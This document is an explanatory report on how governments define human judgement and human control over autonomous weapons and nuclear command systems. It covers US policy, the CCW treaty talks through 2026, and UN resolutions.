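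### The revision ordered in June 2026

President Trump ordered another update in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary) 90 days to issue it and required annual reviews after that. The update was therefore due by 28 September at the latest. IANS, an Indian news agency relaying the *Washington Post*, reported that the department had not released it by late September.

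The memorandum accuses rival countries of using military AI with little regard for "appropriate human oversight" and requires American systems to be "controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", without specifying that a person must do either. It doesn't tell the department whether to keep or drop the phrase about human judgement.

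The memorandum also requires that no company be able to disable or substantially change a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This gives the state control over its suppliers, but a weapon could meet the requirement without any soldier watching it. In its introduction to an assessment by Nguyen and Horowitz, the Council on Foreign Relations noted that the memorandum places accountability in the chain of command rather than with outside regulators.

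Other Pentagon documents suggest that the department wants more room for autonomy. It revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing the change, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, since the doctrine's chapter is about the future and the official described current practice.

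Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the directive's definitions over replacing them. These definitions matter in practice because they determine which weapons go to senior officials.

### A loitering munition launched for two hours

A loitering munition is a drone that waits over an area and strikes targets its sensors recognise. Suppose a commander launches one at six in the morning to destroy the mobile radars that guide enemy anti-aircraft missiles. She sets it to search a square ten kilometres on each side for two hours and attack any vehicle whose signal and shape match those radars. Her surveillance pictures show farmland and an empty road. At 7.40 the munition finds a radar in a farmyard, where two ambulances pulled in ten minutes earlier. It cannot recognise ambulances, and it attacks the radar.

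Under the 2023 directive, the commander's instructions determine whether the munition is semi-autonomous or autonomous. It would be semi-autonomous if she had picked out one particular radar and it had only homed in on that radar. But she gave it a type of vehicle as its target, which the directive does not count as a "specific target group", so the munition is autonomous. Because it is being used to attack, not to defend a base or ship, it needs senior approval.

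The senior officials would check, among other things, that the munition keeps to the time and area its commander intends and that its design and planned use account for risks to non-targets. They might decide that software unable to recognise an ambulance fails the second check. But if they approved the munition for open country, nobody would have to look at the farmyard at 7.40. The commander exercised her judgement at six, and the directive further requires only that she did so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war.

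The department's ethical principles call for the ability to deactivate systems that show "unintended behavior". This might not help here, because the munition is doing what its engineers designed it to do. The directive also requires clear procedures for switching functions off, which might include a recall command, but an operator who can't see the farmyard has no reason to send it.

Under Article 36's 2013 test, the launch counts as a positive action and the commander can be held accountable for the result. But the attack doesn't meet the test's information requirement, because she doesn't know which vehicle the munition has selected or what is parked beside it. At an online meeting of diplomats and campaigners in May 2025, Human Rights Watch similarly argued that people should exercise control at the time of attack, because only then can they judge whether the expected civilian harm is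 excessive (Varella, 2025, *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*).

The International Committee of the Red Cross supports human control but doesn't draw that conclusion. It told the same meeting that people must control a weapon's effects but needn't have direct control of it at all times. On that view, the commander could limit the munition to ten minutes over one square kilometre of desert that she had just checked, so that what she knew at launch would probably still be true when it struck.

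Suppose the munition has no autonomous mode. It sends the operator a picture and waits for her approval, but she is watching eleven other drones and has four seconds to decide. Roff and Moyes would say this isn't control. Under the directive, however, the operator selects each target, so the weapon is semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review. The Pentagon could therefore examine a weapon that relies on hurried approval less closely than one that strikes autonomously within narrow limits, although its general requirement of appropriate judgement covers both.

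### The case for appropriate judgement

A warship facing a dozen incoming missiles may have seconds to respond. If a sailor had to approve each interception, some missiles would probably get through. The American standard of appropriate human judgement easily covers this case, because the crew can use its judgement when it switches on the defensive system. Supporters of meaningful human control can also allow such systems, but they have to explain why the decision to switch one on is enough control at sea but not over farmland.

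The United States also argues that its approach fits existing law. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid excessive civilian harm, but no treaty article requires a human to control the weapon. At the May 2025 meeting, American officials said that human control was only one way to comply with these rules. They preferred to spell out the rules and the measures to implement them, because states understand "human control" differently.

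Although Australia and the United Kingdom supported control language as a way forward, they agreed with the United States that existing law does not make control a separate requirement. The United Kingdom added that control is essential for complying with the law. Austria thought control was closer to existing rules than the United States did, and replied that states meet in such forums to make new law when technology makes it necessary.

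*Machine Learning Weapons* (2020) argues that human control can become unnecessary for compliance with the law of war, or even detrimental to it. For example, a frightened soldier might override a system that had correctly held its fire. How often this would happen is an empirical question and would depend on the weapon, but the possibility is a good reason not to assume that another approval step always protects civilians.

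### The case for meaningful control

"Appropriate" sets no fixed minimum for human judgement. The Pentagon decides what is appropriate for its own weapons, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The policy's current wording would allow a future official to approve a munition that spends two weeks searching for a target.

Article 36 explained in a 2016 paper why existing law might not prevent this. The law's main rules apply to each "attack", and a military can read that word more and more broadly. It might treat the two-hour search as one attack, and later do the same for a two-week search over a whole province. The commander would still make one judgement, but it would cover forty strikes that she knew nothing about. If militaries can stretch the law in this way, the American formula's fit with existing law is a weakness.

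The group also objected to treating the legal rules as problems for software to solve. No formula says how many civilian deaths a destroyed radar is worth. Commanders have to make a moral judgement, and the law develops as people argue about those judgements. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) described the decision over life and death as a power that had previously belonged only to humans. (The IHRC is Harvard Law School's human rights clinic.)

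But governments can weaken "control" too. Russia told the May 2025 meeting that people could exercise control by limiting a weapon's targets, duration and area, or by being able to deactivate it. The campaigners list much the same measures, but Russia wanted each state to choose its own methods. The word "meaningful" would rule out the worst cases, such as an operator who understands nothing about what she is approving, but governments would have to agree on actual limits to rule out the two-week search.

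The Americans are probably right that the details matter more than the label. Article 36 made a similar point at the meeting, calling such terms an "overarching shorthand" that needs more specific rules to support it. The remaining disagreement is whether those rules should include a minimum that applies even when a military finds it inconvenient. In the treaty talks, negotiators have tried to combine the two formulas as "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

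### What governments endorsed outside the treaty talks

None of the main non-binding texts on military AI contains the phrase "meaningful human control".

| Text | Words on the human role | Support |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | Human oversight; humans remain responsible and accountable | About 60 states, including the United States and China |
| Political Declaration, final version, November 2023 | Appropriate care; context-informed judgements; a human chain of command | 58 states by November 2024 |
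| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | Appropriate human involvement, including measures on "human judgment and control" | 61 states at the summit, including the United States but not China |
| General Assembly resolution 79/239, December 2024 | Neither formula | 159 for, 2 against, 5 abstentions |
| REAIM document, A Coruña, February 2026 | Human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons; clear chains of command | 35 of about 85 states attending |

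The Hague text mentions the limits on human time and capacity, which is useful because an overseer with only a few seconds to act can do little. But it calls only for "human oversight", the weakest of the terms.

The United States published the first version of its Political Declaration at the same summit, and the version it opened for endorsement that November was weaker in several places. The February version called for personnel to exercise "appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment". The final text kept only "appropriate care" and dropped the American formula on human judgement. A separate clause on training still refers to judgement, but it concerns what personnel should understand before they use or approve a system.

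The February text called on states to design military AI so that people could disengage or deactivate a system that behaved in unintended ways. The final version gives this ability as an example of an "appropriate" safeguard. The drafters also removed a clause on human control over nuclear weapons.

The United States consulted other governments between the two versions, and some may have objected to the phrase about judgement because they preferred "control". That would help explain why Austria, a leading supporter of meaningful human control, could endorse the revised version. The declaration mentions a "responsible human chain of command and control", but in military language this means authority over forces, not direct control of each weapon. Fifty-eight states endorsed the declaration, but China, Russia, India and Brazil did not.

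The Seoul Blueprint has the most useful wording of the five because it links judgement and control directly to the use of force, although it lets states decide which measures are appropriate. The United States accepted that wording in September 2024, under President Biden. By May 2025, its diplomats opposed putting judgement and control together "in a single package". The change of president probably explains part of this shift, though the diplomats could argue that a voluntary blueprint differs from draft treaty language.

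The Netherlands and South Korea proposed resolution 79/239, and only Russia and North Korea voted against it. The General Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle, encouraged further discussion and requested a report from the Secretary-General, none of which required governments to take a position on who decides to fire.

Support fell sharply at A Coruña, where both the United States and China declined to sign, Reuters reported. Strict wording is unlikely to be the main reason, because the principles on human responsibility and chains of command were close to those already in the United States' own declaration.

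## Human control in the treaty talks on autonomous weapons

Thirty-five states endorsed the A Coruña document without the United States and China. The CCW's talks on autonomous weapons require consensus, so no group of states can go ahead without the others. Governments in these talks worked on a clause about human control from 2024 to 2026.

### From human responsibility to human control

The CCW's parties set up the GGE in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles, which the United States helped to draft. Under these principles, as the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) summarises them, the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons, and nobody can delegate responsibility for complying with it to a machine.

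That establishes who is responsible for an attack, but not what that person must know or be able to do. For example, a commander who launches a munition to hunt for enemy radars for two hours could accept responsibility for hitting ambulances parked beside one of the radars, even if she had no means of sparing them.

In 2023 the parties told the GGE to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", meaning material for a possible treaty. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, merged governments' proposals into a "rolling text" that he kept revising. In the version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the main clause begins, "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed". The purpose is to keep the use and effects of the weapons in line with international law, "in particular IHL" (international humanitarian law, another name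 for the law of war). States "should" ensure this through measures that include:

- a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations
- limits on the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
- a bar on the system significantly changing its own mission without human intervention
- timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism such as self-destruction
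- a defined perimeter, and use only against military objects

The radar hunt would meet most of these because the commander has set a target type, a time limit and a square on the map, but she would also have to limit the number of strikes. Because of the "and/or", a munition that destroys itself after two hours would not need a recall command. "Context-appropriate" also leaves the timing of control open. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that in 2025 the Chair had asked governments whether the term meant that people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, before the system selects a target.

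### Why "control" moved to the front

In March 2026 the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute. When the GGE met for its last session on 31 August, the Chair offered a different compromise, changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment".

Much of the public evidence on this argument comes from transcripts such as the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Speech recognition software produced them, and the UN warns that they are not official records. The software rendered "LAWS" as "laws" and garbled several names, so a delegate's exact words may differ from the transcript.

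Israel supported the new order because the old phrase, read as a single concept, might suggest that a person must control the weapon throughout its operation. The United Kingdom argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls the law may require, and that the essential thing is for human judgement to put the law into effect. According to *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*, a South Korean campaigner's account of the session in OhmyNews, the United States led this group, which also included Japan and South Korea.

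Egypt objected that if the text listed control before human judgement, a state might claim to comply just by fitting safety devices to a machine. Pakistan similarly argued that if "human" described only the judgement, control could be something the system applies to itself. Norway said even the old phrase had been "a major concession".

China also preferred the old order and wanted human control at the core of the clause. But it opposed some of the details that would define that control, asking the Chair to remove the limits on duration and area from the list of measures because the right limits depend on the battle.

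The agreed text kept the new order. The change may matter less than its opponents feared, because the text also makes clear that human beings exercise the control, "directly or indirectly". Greece had accepted the change for that reason.

### What a commander must do after launch

The more important dispute was over whether a judgement made before launch is enough. Under the Chair's draft, people could exercise control directly or indirectly "provided they determine", from the anticipated effects, that the attack will be lawful. Pakistan warned that a commander could satisfy this clause by making the determination in good faith, regardless of whether she could restrain the weapon afterwards. Norway pointed out that the law of war requires constant care, which can mean reassessing an attack when circumstances change (for example, if two ambulances pull into a farmyard).

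Ireland proposed that people must remain able to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore called this impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds, and said it contradicted the idea of autonomy. Finland noted that every weapon has a point after which no person can call back the attack, and argued that an autonomous weapon's own software might still abort it then.

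Norway replied that the Irish wording did not demand constant control. If the law requires a judgement at some moment, somebody must be able to apply it to the weapon at that moment. This answers Singapore fairly well, but it doesn't settle how often the law requires a new judgement during a two-hour search. Israel's position was furthest from Norway's, and it opposed any wording that might require a human determination for each use.

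Ireland and Norway pressed for several days and got a sentence added to the final report. According to that sentence, which OhmyNews quotes, people "need to exercise judgement to determine those measures necessary" for complying with the law and "to implement such measures in practice", however they exercise control. A commander must therefore do more than conclude that her attack is lawful. She might, for example, have to shrink the search area or arrange a way to stop the munition if civilians appear.

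But the sentence omits the Irish wording "throughout the operation of the system". She could decide on her measures at 6:00 a.m., carry them out by 6:05, and have no way to intervene at 7:40.

### What the final report lost

The GGE officially adopted its report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on 4 September 2026. The closed talks went on until about three the next morning, but delegates "stop the clock" when they run late, so the official date did not change. The table shows the December text beside the outcome.

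| Subject | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Law to uphold | International law, "in particular IHL" | International law applicable in armed conflict |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account | Removed |
| Making, buying, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply | States "shall refrain" | Removed |
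| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Removed |
| Weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | Diluted, according to Brazil |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability | Not in this version, but in other drafts | Absent |

The final bargaining was held in private, so the public record doesn't show who asked for every deletion. Human Rights Watch (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. Austria blamed "a few delegations" for last-minute changes.

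**Design, development and stockpiles.** The Chair said he deleted the clause on manufacture and stockpiling because governments could not agree whether it should be an obligation or a recommendation. OhmyNews reports that seven states, including Germany, Austria and Brazil, put their regret on the record. South Korea had asked for exceptions for research, training and the development of countermeasures, although the December text already allowed the last two. Without the clause, an army could buy large numbers of munitions that it could never lawfully use, and it would go against the agreed elements only when it fired one. The report still includes legal reviews, which might catch the problem earlier.

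States disagreed over which body of law the report should refer to. Israel wanted only international humanitarian law, to keep out obligations from other fields. Bangladesh and Pakistan wanted all applicable international law, because autonomous weapons also raise questions of state responsibility and criminal law. The agreed phrase, "international law applicable in armed conflict", came from the United States and falls between the two positions. Norway read it as including human rights law wherever that law applies in war. Human Rights Watch describes the report as reduced to international humanitarian law alone, which seems to overstate how much was lost.

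**Human review of targets.** In December the draft required the human who assessed the legal obligations to consider, in particular, the effects of how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. This was the closest the draft came to a human review of targets chosen by software. China asked to delete that detail because countries understand legal responsibility differently, and Israel wanted the whole assessment removed, calling its link with ethics and the chain of command confusing. Panama later regretted the loss of some guidance on applying judgement and control in practice.

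Even in its strongest form, the passage would not have required anyone to approve each target, since the assessment could take place before launch. A weapon is not autonomous under the report if people approve its targets. Israel's Lavender system, for example, proposed tens of thousands of people as targets in Gaza, and operators often spent about twenty seconds on each before authorising a strike, according to the Lieber Institute. Because a person authorised the strikes, rules based on the GGE's elements might not cover them.

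**Predictability and traceability.** Brazil complained that "all the previous versions" of the text had included reliability, predictability and traceability. The December version does not include them, but a list by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, shows that the Chair issued further versions in June, July and September, so he may have restored the words and then removed them again. Commanders can't plan around a munition whose behavior they can't predict, and investigators may be unable to hold anyone responsible if they can't trace what it did. The Chair told governments that the report still requires people to be able to understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects, which preserves some of the idea of predictability but much less of traceability.

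The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had asked governments in August to keep the draft's prohibitions and not to weaken its description of an autonomous weapon. It had more success with the description than with the prohibitions.

### Which weapons the clause covers

A requirement of human control is of little use if states can define their weapons so that it doesn't apply. Paragraph 25 of the report defines an autonomous weapon as one "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results and without intervention by an operator. The definition excludes weapons that people direct at a "specific group of targets".

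Pakistan feared that an army would describe a group by its appearance, such as men in khaki carrying long objects, and claim that the exclusion applied. The munition could then select targets among farmers carrying tools. Pakistan, the ICRC, Brazil, Austria, Norway and Bangladesh asked for the wording "group of specific targets" instead, but did not get it.

The Chair addressed much of this worry in a statement before adoption. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that the attackers must themselves determine the group, such as a particular formation. If they give the weapon only a category and it selects the objects, it is still an autonomous weapon. The radar munition would therefore be covered. Colombia wants future negotiators to work from this statement, but the statement is not part of the paragraph, and a government could later dispute its weight.

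*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the lawyer Aurel Sari in EJIL: Talk!, identifies another problem with the draft text. Earlier drafts required a weapon's parts to be "functionally integrated", while the final one requires only that they operate together. If any of fifty sensors in a network might supply the target, it is hard to know in advance which belong to the weapon and need a legal review. The Chair considered the two phrases equivalent.

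### How governments read the surviving words

Türkiye joined the consensus only after putting its own interpretation on the record. In its view, "control and human judgment" sets no standard beyond existing law and doesn't require constant direct control. It reads "must" in the report as reflecting obligations that a state already has. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains many of the detailed rules on attacks, so on this reading some of the report's requirements may place no new obligations on it. It also opposes using the GGE's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

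A week later, at the meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia repeated that each state should choose its own methods of human control and said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Under that position, Russia could approve of the report's clause on control and still decide that entering coordinates is sufficient.

Austria told the same meeting that humans "must always remain in control" of these weapons. It wanted a treaty partly because it feared that many different national interpretations would undermine the law. That fear seems reasonable given the Russian and Turkish statements.

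The ICRC's reading is less absolute than Austria's. In September it repeated that people need to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, not necessarily the weapon itself. It can therefore accept the word "indirectly", provided that the limits on targets, time and area are mandatory in every case, though the details can vary. Israel, South Korea, the United States and Canada regard this list of limits as examples. Norway praised the Chair's introduction to the list for making the measures neither mandatory nor optional, which probably explains how both sides could accept it.

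Nicole van Rooijen, who heads the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, said the text affirmed the need for substantial human control and called that the decisive point, according to Watson's *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»*.

Both organisations want restrictions that go beyond the clause. In the August paper where it defended the draft's prohibitions, the ICRC also proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. It would limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives "by nature", such as a radar or a tank, but not a school that soldiers are using as a base. Objects that are military by nature are much less likely to become civilian before the munition arrives. Stop Killer Robots would also prohibit weapons that people cannot meaningfully control. The GGE's report contains no ban on weapons that target people.

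### The Review Conference of November 2026

Support for negotiations grew quickly in the year before the conference. Reaching Critical Will (2025) reported that 42 states said in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. By August 2026 the number was over 70, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), and Human Rights Watch counted 76 after the GGE's last session. Seventy of those 76 were parties to the CCW, a majority of its membership.

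Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations on a legally binding instrument. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters reporting. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots had asked for a one-year mandate, arguing in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that only a deadline would produce results.

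The objections had been clear since the preparatory meeting in September. The United States wanted several years, more sessions and technical subgroups for governments to work out how existing law applies to these weapons and when a modified system needs a new legal review. Singapore, which also hopes for binding rules, argued that a premature treaty without the states that build the weapons would hardly be effective. Brazil had already said that simply continuing the discussions was unacceptable, and Panama suggested that if they did continue, governments should at least cut the meetings to five days.

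Some formal meetings at the conference were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, diplomats said in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Anews reported that procedural disputes also prevented governments from reviewing how well states were carrying out the CCW's existing rules, which disappointed Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief.

The mandate of 21 November lets the GGE draw up an instrument by 2028 without prejudging its legal nature. The group now has to produce the instrument itself, not just its elements as under the old mandate. This is still much less than the seven states proposed, since the result could be voluntary guidelines. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a treaty concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, while one diplomat from a pro-treaty country told reporters that the outcome was disappointing but could have been far worse.

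Julien Thoeni, the Swiss president of the conference, expects the new talks to work out which weapons states can prohibit under the law of war and which they can only regulate, Yeni Şafak reported. If governments agreed on a minimum level of control that a weapon must allow, they could ban weapons that don't meet it, but the September wording of the clause on control gives no minimum.

### What the consensus rule did

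Under the consensus rule, the 70 parties that wanted negotiations could not use their majority. The rule also affected the GGE's report before anyone blocked it. When delegates could not agree on how strong a clause should be, the easiest way to reach consensus was to delete it, as happened with the clause on manufacture, even though nearly everyone may have preferred a weak clause to none.

States that wanted more had complained about this before. Stern reported that after the 2021 Review Conference, Switzerland, also speaking for Germany, expressed regret that some countries were misusing the rule to block changes. Human Rights Watch said in November 2026 that these countries were "weaponizing" it.

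One advantage of the consensus rule is that the United States, Russia, China and Israel have all accepted that control and human judgement are needed, six months after the American delegation refused to say "human control". A majority could have adopted stronger wording in September, but probably without those four states. How much their acceptance matters depends on whose interpretation prevails, and Türkiye's statement shows that a government can join a consensus while denying that it changes anything.

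The General Assembly decides by majority, so its votes give some idea of what governments would do if none had a veto. In its First Committee, 164 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, 161 in 2024, 156 in 2025 and 163 in 2026. Support held up as the requests became more ambitious, though voting for a recommendation commits a government to little. The first resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and the second set up consultations in New York. The third looked ahead to "future negotiation", and the ICRC describes the fourth as a call to negotiate an instrument.

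Some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for talks outside the CCW, according to InfoCom. Stop Killer Robots made the same case in 2021, citing the ban on anti-personnel mines, which willing states adopted first before pressing the rest to follow. South Africa wants a treaty but warned in September against moving the talks, because separate forums could deepen the divisions between states. A treaty negotiated outside the CCW could contain a much firmer rule on human control. It would bind Russia and the United States only if they joined, though the GGE hasn't agreed anything that binds them either.

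## Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons

The CCW deals with conventional weapons, so nuclear-armed states have made their statements on human control over nuclear weapons elsewhere. In its usual form, this commitment is the narrowest of the control commitments because it covers a single decision, which only a few leaders could take and none has taken since 1945. It is also the one that rival powers have come closest to sharing. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet from an American research group, lists statements by China, France, India, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, which are all the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea.

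Leaders give up little by promising to keep human control over nuclear weapons, because letting software order a launch would mean giving away their own power. A warship's crew may need an autonomous system to stop a missile in time, but no government openly claims to need a machine that can start a nuclear war. The temptation to automate a launch is greatest for a state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to transmit a launch order if that happened, though by most accounts it left the last step to officers in a bunker.

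### Where AI could enter nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems warn of an attack, help leaders choose a response and carry their orders to the forces. Suppose a country's satellites detect heat that may come from missile launches. Early-warning software compares it with radar data and calculates a 94% chance that forty missiles are on their way. A second program estimates their targets and gives the president three possible responses, recommending the second. She has ten minutes to decide. If she gives an order, a communications network carries it to the launch crews. Software could route the message, assign targets or, if it had replaced the crews, fire the missiles.

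AI is most likely to be used in the first two stages. According to *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by the advocacy group Encode, American law allows AI in early warning and strategic communications as long as people make the final decision on whether to use nuclear weapons.

*Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a paper from Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), describes several dangers of using AI in nuclear decisions. Developers have little real data on which to train or test such systems, so the 94% figure may be close to meaningless outside a simulation. An enemy could corrupt the training data so that the software ignores certain threats. Fast answers leave less time for deliberation and diplomacy, and operators under pressure may trust a program's recommendation because it looks more objective than a colleague's.

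### The 2022 and 2024 statements

France, the United Kingdom and the United States (2022) promised in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* to keep "human control and involvement" in every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. They submitted this working paper to a conference reviewing the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises only these three, Russia and China as nuclear powers. The paper doesn't mention AI. The three governments described the promise as "consistent with long-standing policy", so they weren't offering to change anything.

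"Informing" is the most valuable word in the promise because it extends human control to the warning and the list of options. The main limit is the word "critical", since each government decides for itself which actions qualify. A separate clause in the paper covers giving leaders "sufficient time to gather information" in a crisis, which would matter to an official who had only ten minutes to decide.

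In May 2024 an American official, Paul Dean, said his government would welcome the same statement from China and Russia, as GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot* reported. China made a shorter one that November, when President Biden and President Xi met in Lima and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before.

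The sentence on nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi agreed in Lima covers the decision to use them, but not the information behind that decision or how it is carried out. Its phrase "affirmed the need" is also weaker than "will maintain". The two countries had done little to prepare for a more detailed agreement. Their first official talks on AI, held in May 2024, are not believed to have covered nuclear decisions, according to a Reuters report in BusinessLIVE, *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024). The same report says that the Chinese government's summary of the Lima meeting also included the point about human control. Two years later, the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) still found it "unclear" whether either country had taken any steps in line with the statement.

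### The nuclear clause in texts on military AI

Voluntary texts on military AI have not consistently included the three-power wording. The United States included a clause much like it in the February 2023 version of its Political Declaration, but removed it before opening the text for endorsement that November. Perhaps it thought that governments without nuclear weapons would not want to endorse a promise they could not carry out.

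The first REAIM text, from The Hague in February 2023, had no clause on nuclear weapons. The second, the Seoul Blueprint of September 2024, called human control and involvement "especially crucial" in decisions about using them and otherwise repeated the 2022 wording. France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States endorsed the Blueprint, according to the Arms Control Association.

China did not endorse the Blueprint, but two months later it accepted the narrower sentence in Lima. It may have objected to the words "informing and executing", or to something else in the Blueprint, which covers many other subjects.

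Press accounts of the third REAIM document, from A Coruña in February 2026, mention no nuclear clause, though news reports can easily omit one. Even if the document contains such a clause, it could not renew the commitment for the United States or China, because neither endorsed it.

### The General Assembly's resolution on nuclear command

In October 2025, Mexico, Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta put forward a much broader text, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which the UN General Assembly adopted on 1 December as resolution 80/23. Its first operative paragraph "demands" that states maintain "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". The verb is unusually strong for a body that can only make recommendations on disarmament.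 The demand covers the whole system, from the satellites to the launch crews.

In the second paragraph, the Assembly urges nuclear-weapon states to publish doctrines under which such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also urges them to tell "relevant forums" how they implement this, voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security". In the preamble, the Assembly takes note of the Lima statement and the 2022 promise, which it attributes to France and the United Kingdom but not the United States.

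The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). No nuclear-armed state voted for it. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, while China, India and Pakistan abstained.

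France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected in their *Explanation of vote after the vote* (2025) that the resolution did not "sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, and then repeated their 2022 promise. The preamble mentions benefits only for disarmament, such as better verification. RSIS reports that Russia considered it premature for the Assembly to discuss the matter before the nuclear-weapon states had done so among themselves. Pakistan complained that the resolution left out nuclear risks from AI beyond command systems and ignored differences in how states run those systems and what they disclose.

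The three allies' objection seems too minor to explain why they voted against something they say they already do. RSIS suggests that nuclear-weapon states wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct. The American vote also fits a wider policy, according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025). The US delegation opposed a companion resolution on military AI because it might lead to "a global governance regime".

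Some supporters had the opposite worry, that asking for human control might suggest nuclear use was acceptable as long as a human ordered it. Zimbabwe (2025) voted in favour but stated that its vote was not "a license for any use or threat of use".

### Russia's position and other statements in 2026

Russia was the last of the five NPT nuclear powers to make its own statement on human control over nuclear weapons. In its national report for the 2026 NPT Review Conference, it wrote that it ensures "decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons" and that the Russian president decides whether to use them. Strategic Simplicity's *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a nuclear policy newsletter article, welcomed this as the first such Russian statement its author knew of.

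The Russian sentence describes current practice but does not commit Russia to continuing it, although Russia calls the approach "an absolute constant". The sentence mentions "technological progress" but not AI. The phrase "the field of nuclear weapons" covers more than the decision to launch, but it is too vague to establish which tasks require a person.

Russia opposed the Assembly's resolution because it wanted the nuclear-weapon states to talk first. But according to Strategic Simplicity, Russia's report makes clear that it won't pursue risk-reduction measures through that group.

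| Statement | Words on the human role | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| France, United Kingdom and United States, July 2022 | "human control and involvement" | Critical actions in informing and executing the decision |
| United States and China, November 2024 | "human control" | The decision |
| US defence act for 2025 | "positive human actions" | Executing the president's decision |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | "human control and oversight" | All command, control and communications systems |
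| India, February 2026 | "human control" | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
| Russia, 2026 | "decisive human involvement and judgment" | "The field of nuclear weapons" |
| United States, May 2026 | "a human 'in the loop'" | Informing and executing decisions to start or end nuclear use |

No nuclear-armed state is known to have withdrawn its commitment in 2026, and several renewed theirs. France referred to the 2022 promise in its report to the NPT conference. In its May 2026 report, the Trump administration committed to keeping a human in the loop "in all cases". It is unclear whether this is broader or narrower than the Biden administration's 2022 policy, which required a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The new wording allows no exceptions, but a single person somewhere in the process might satisfy it.

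According to the Arms Control Association, China went further in its stated position in a November 2025 white paper, calling for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control without specifying which systems are relevant.

Joint efforts were less successful. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, had asked the NPT conference to address AI in nuclear decisions, but the conference ended without consensus, according to *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (Flatoff, Liang and Clarke, 2026). The United States proposed working groups among the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the NPT, but the Congressional Research Service notes that these proposals had "not yet gained consensus."

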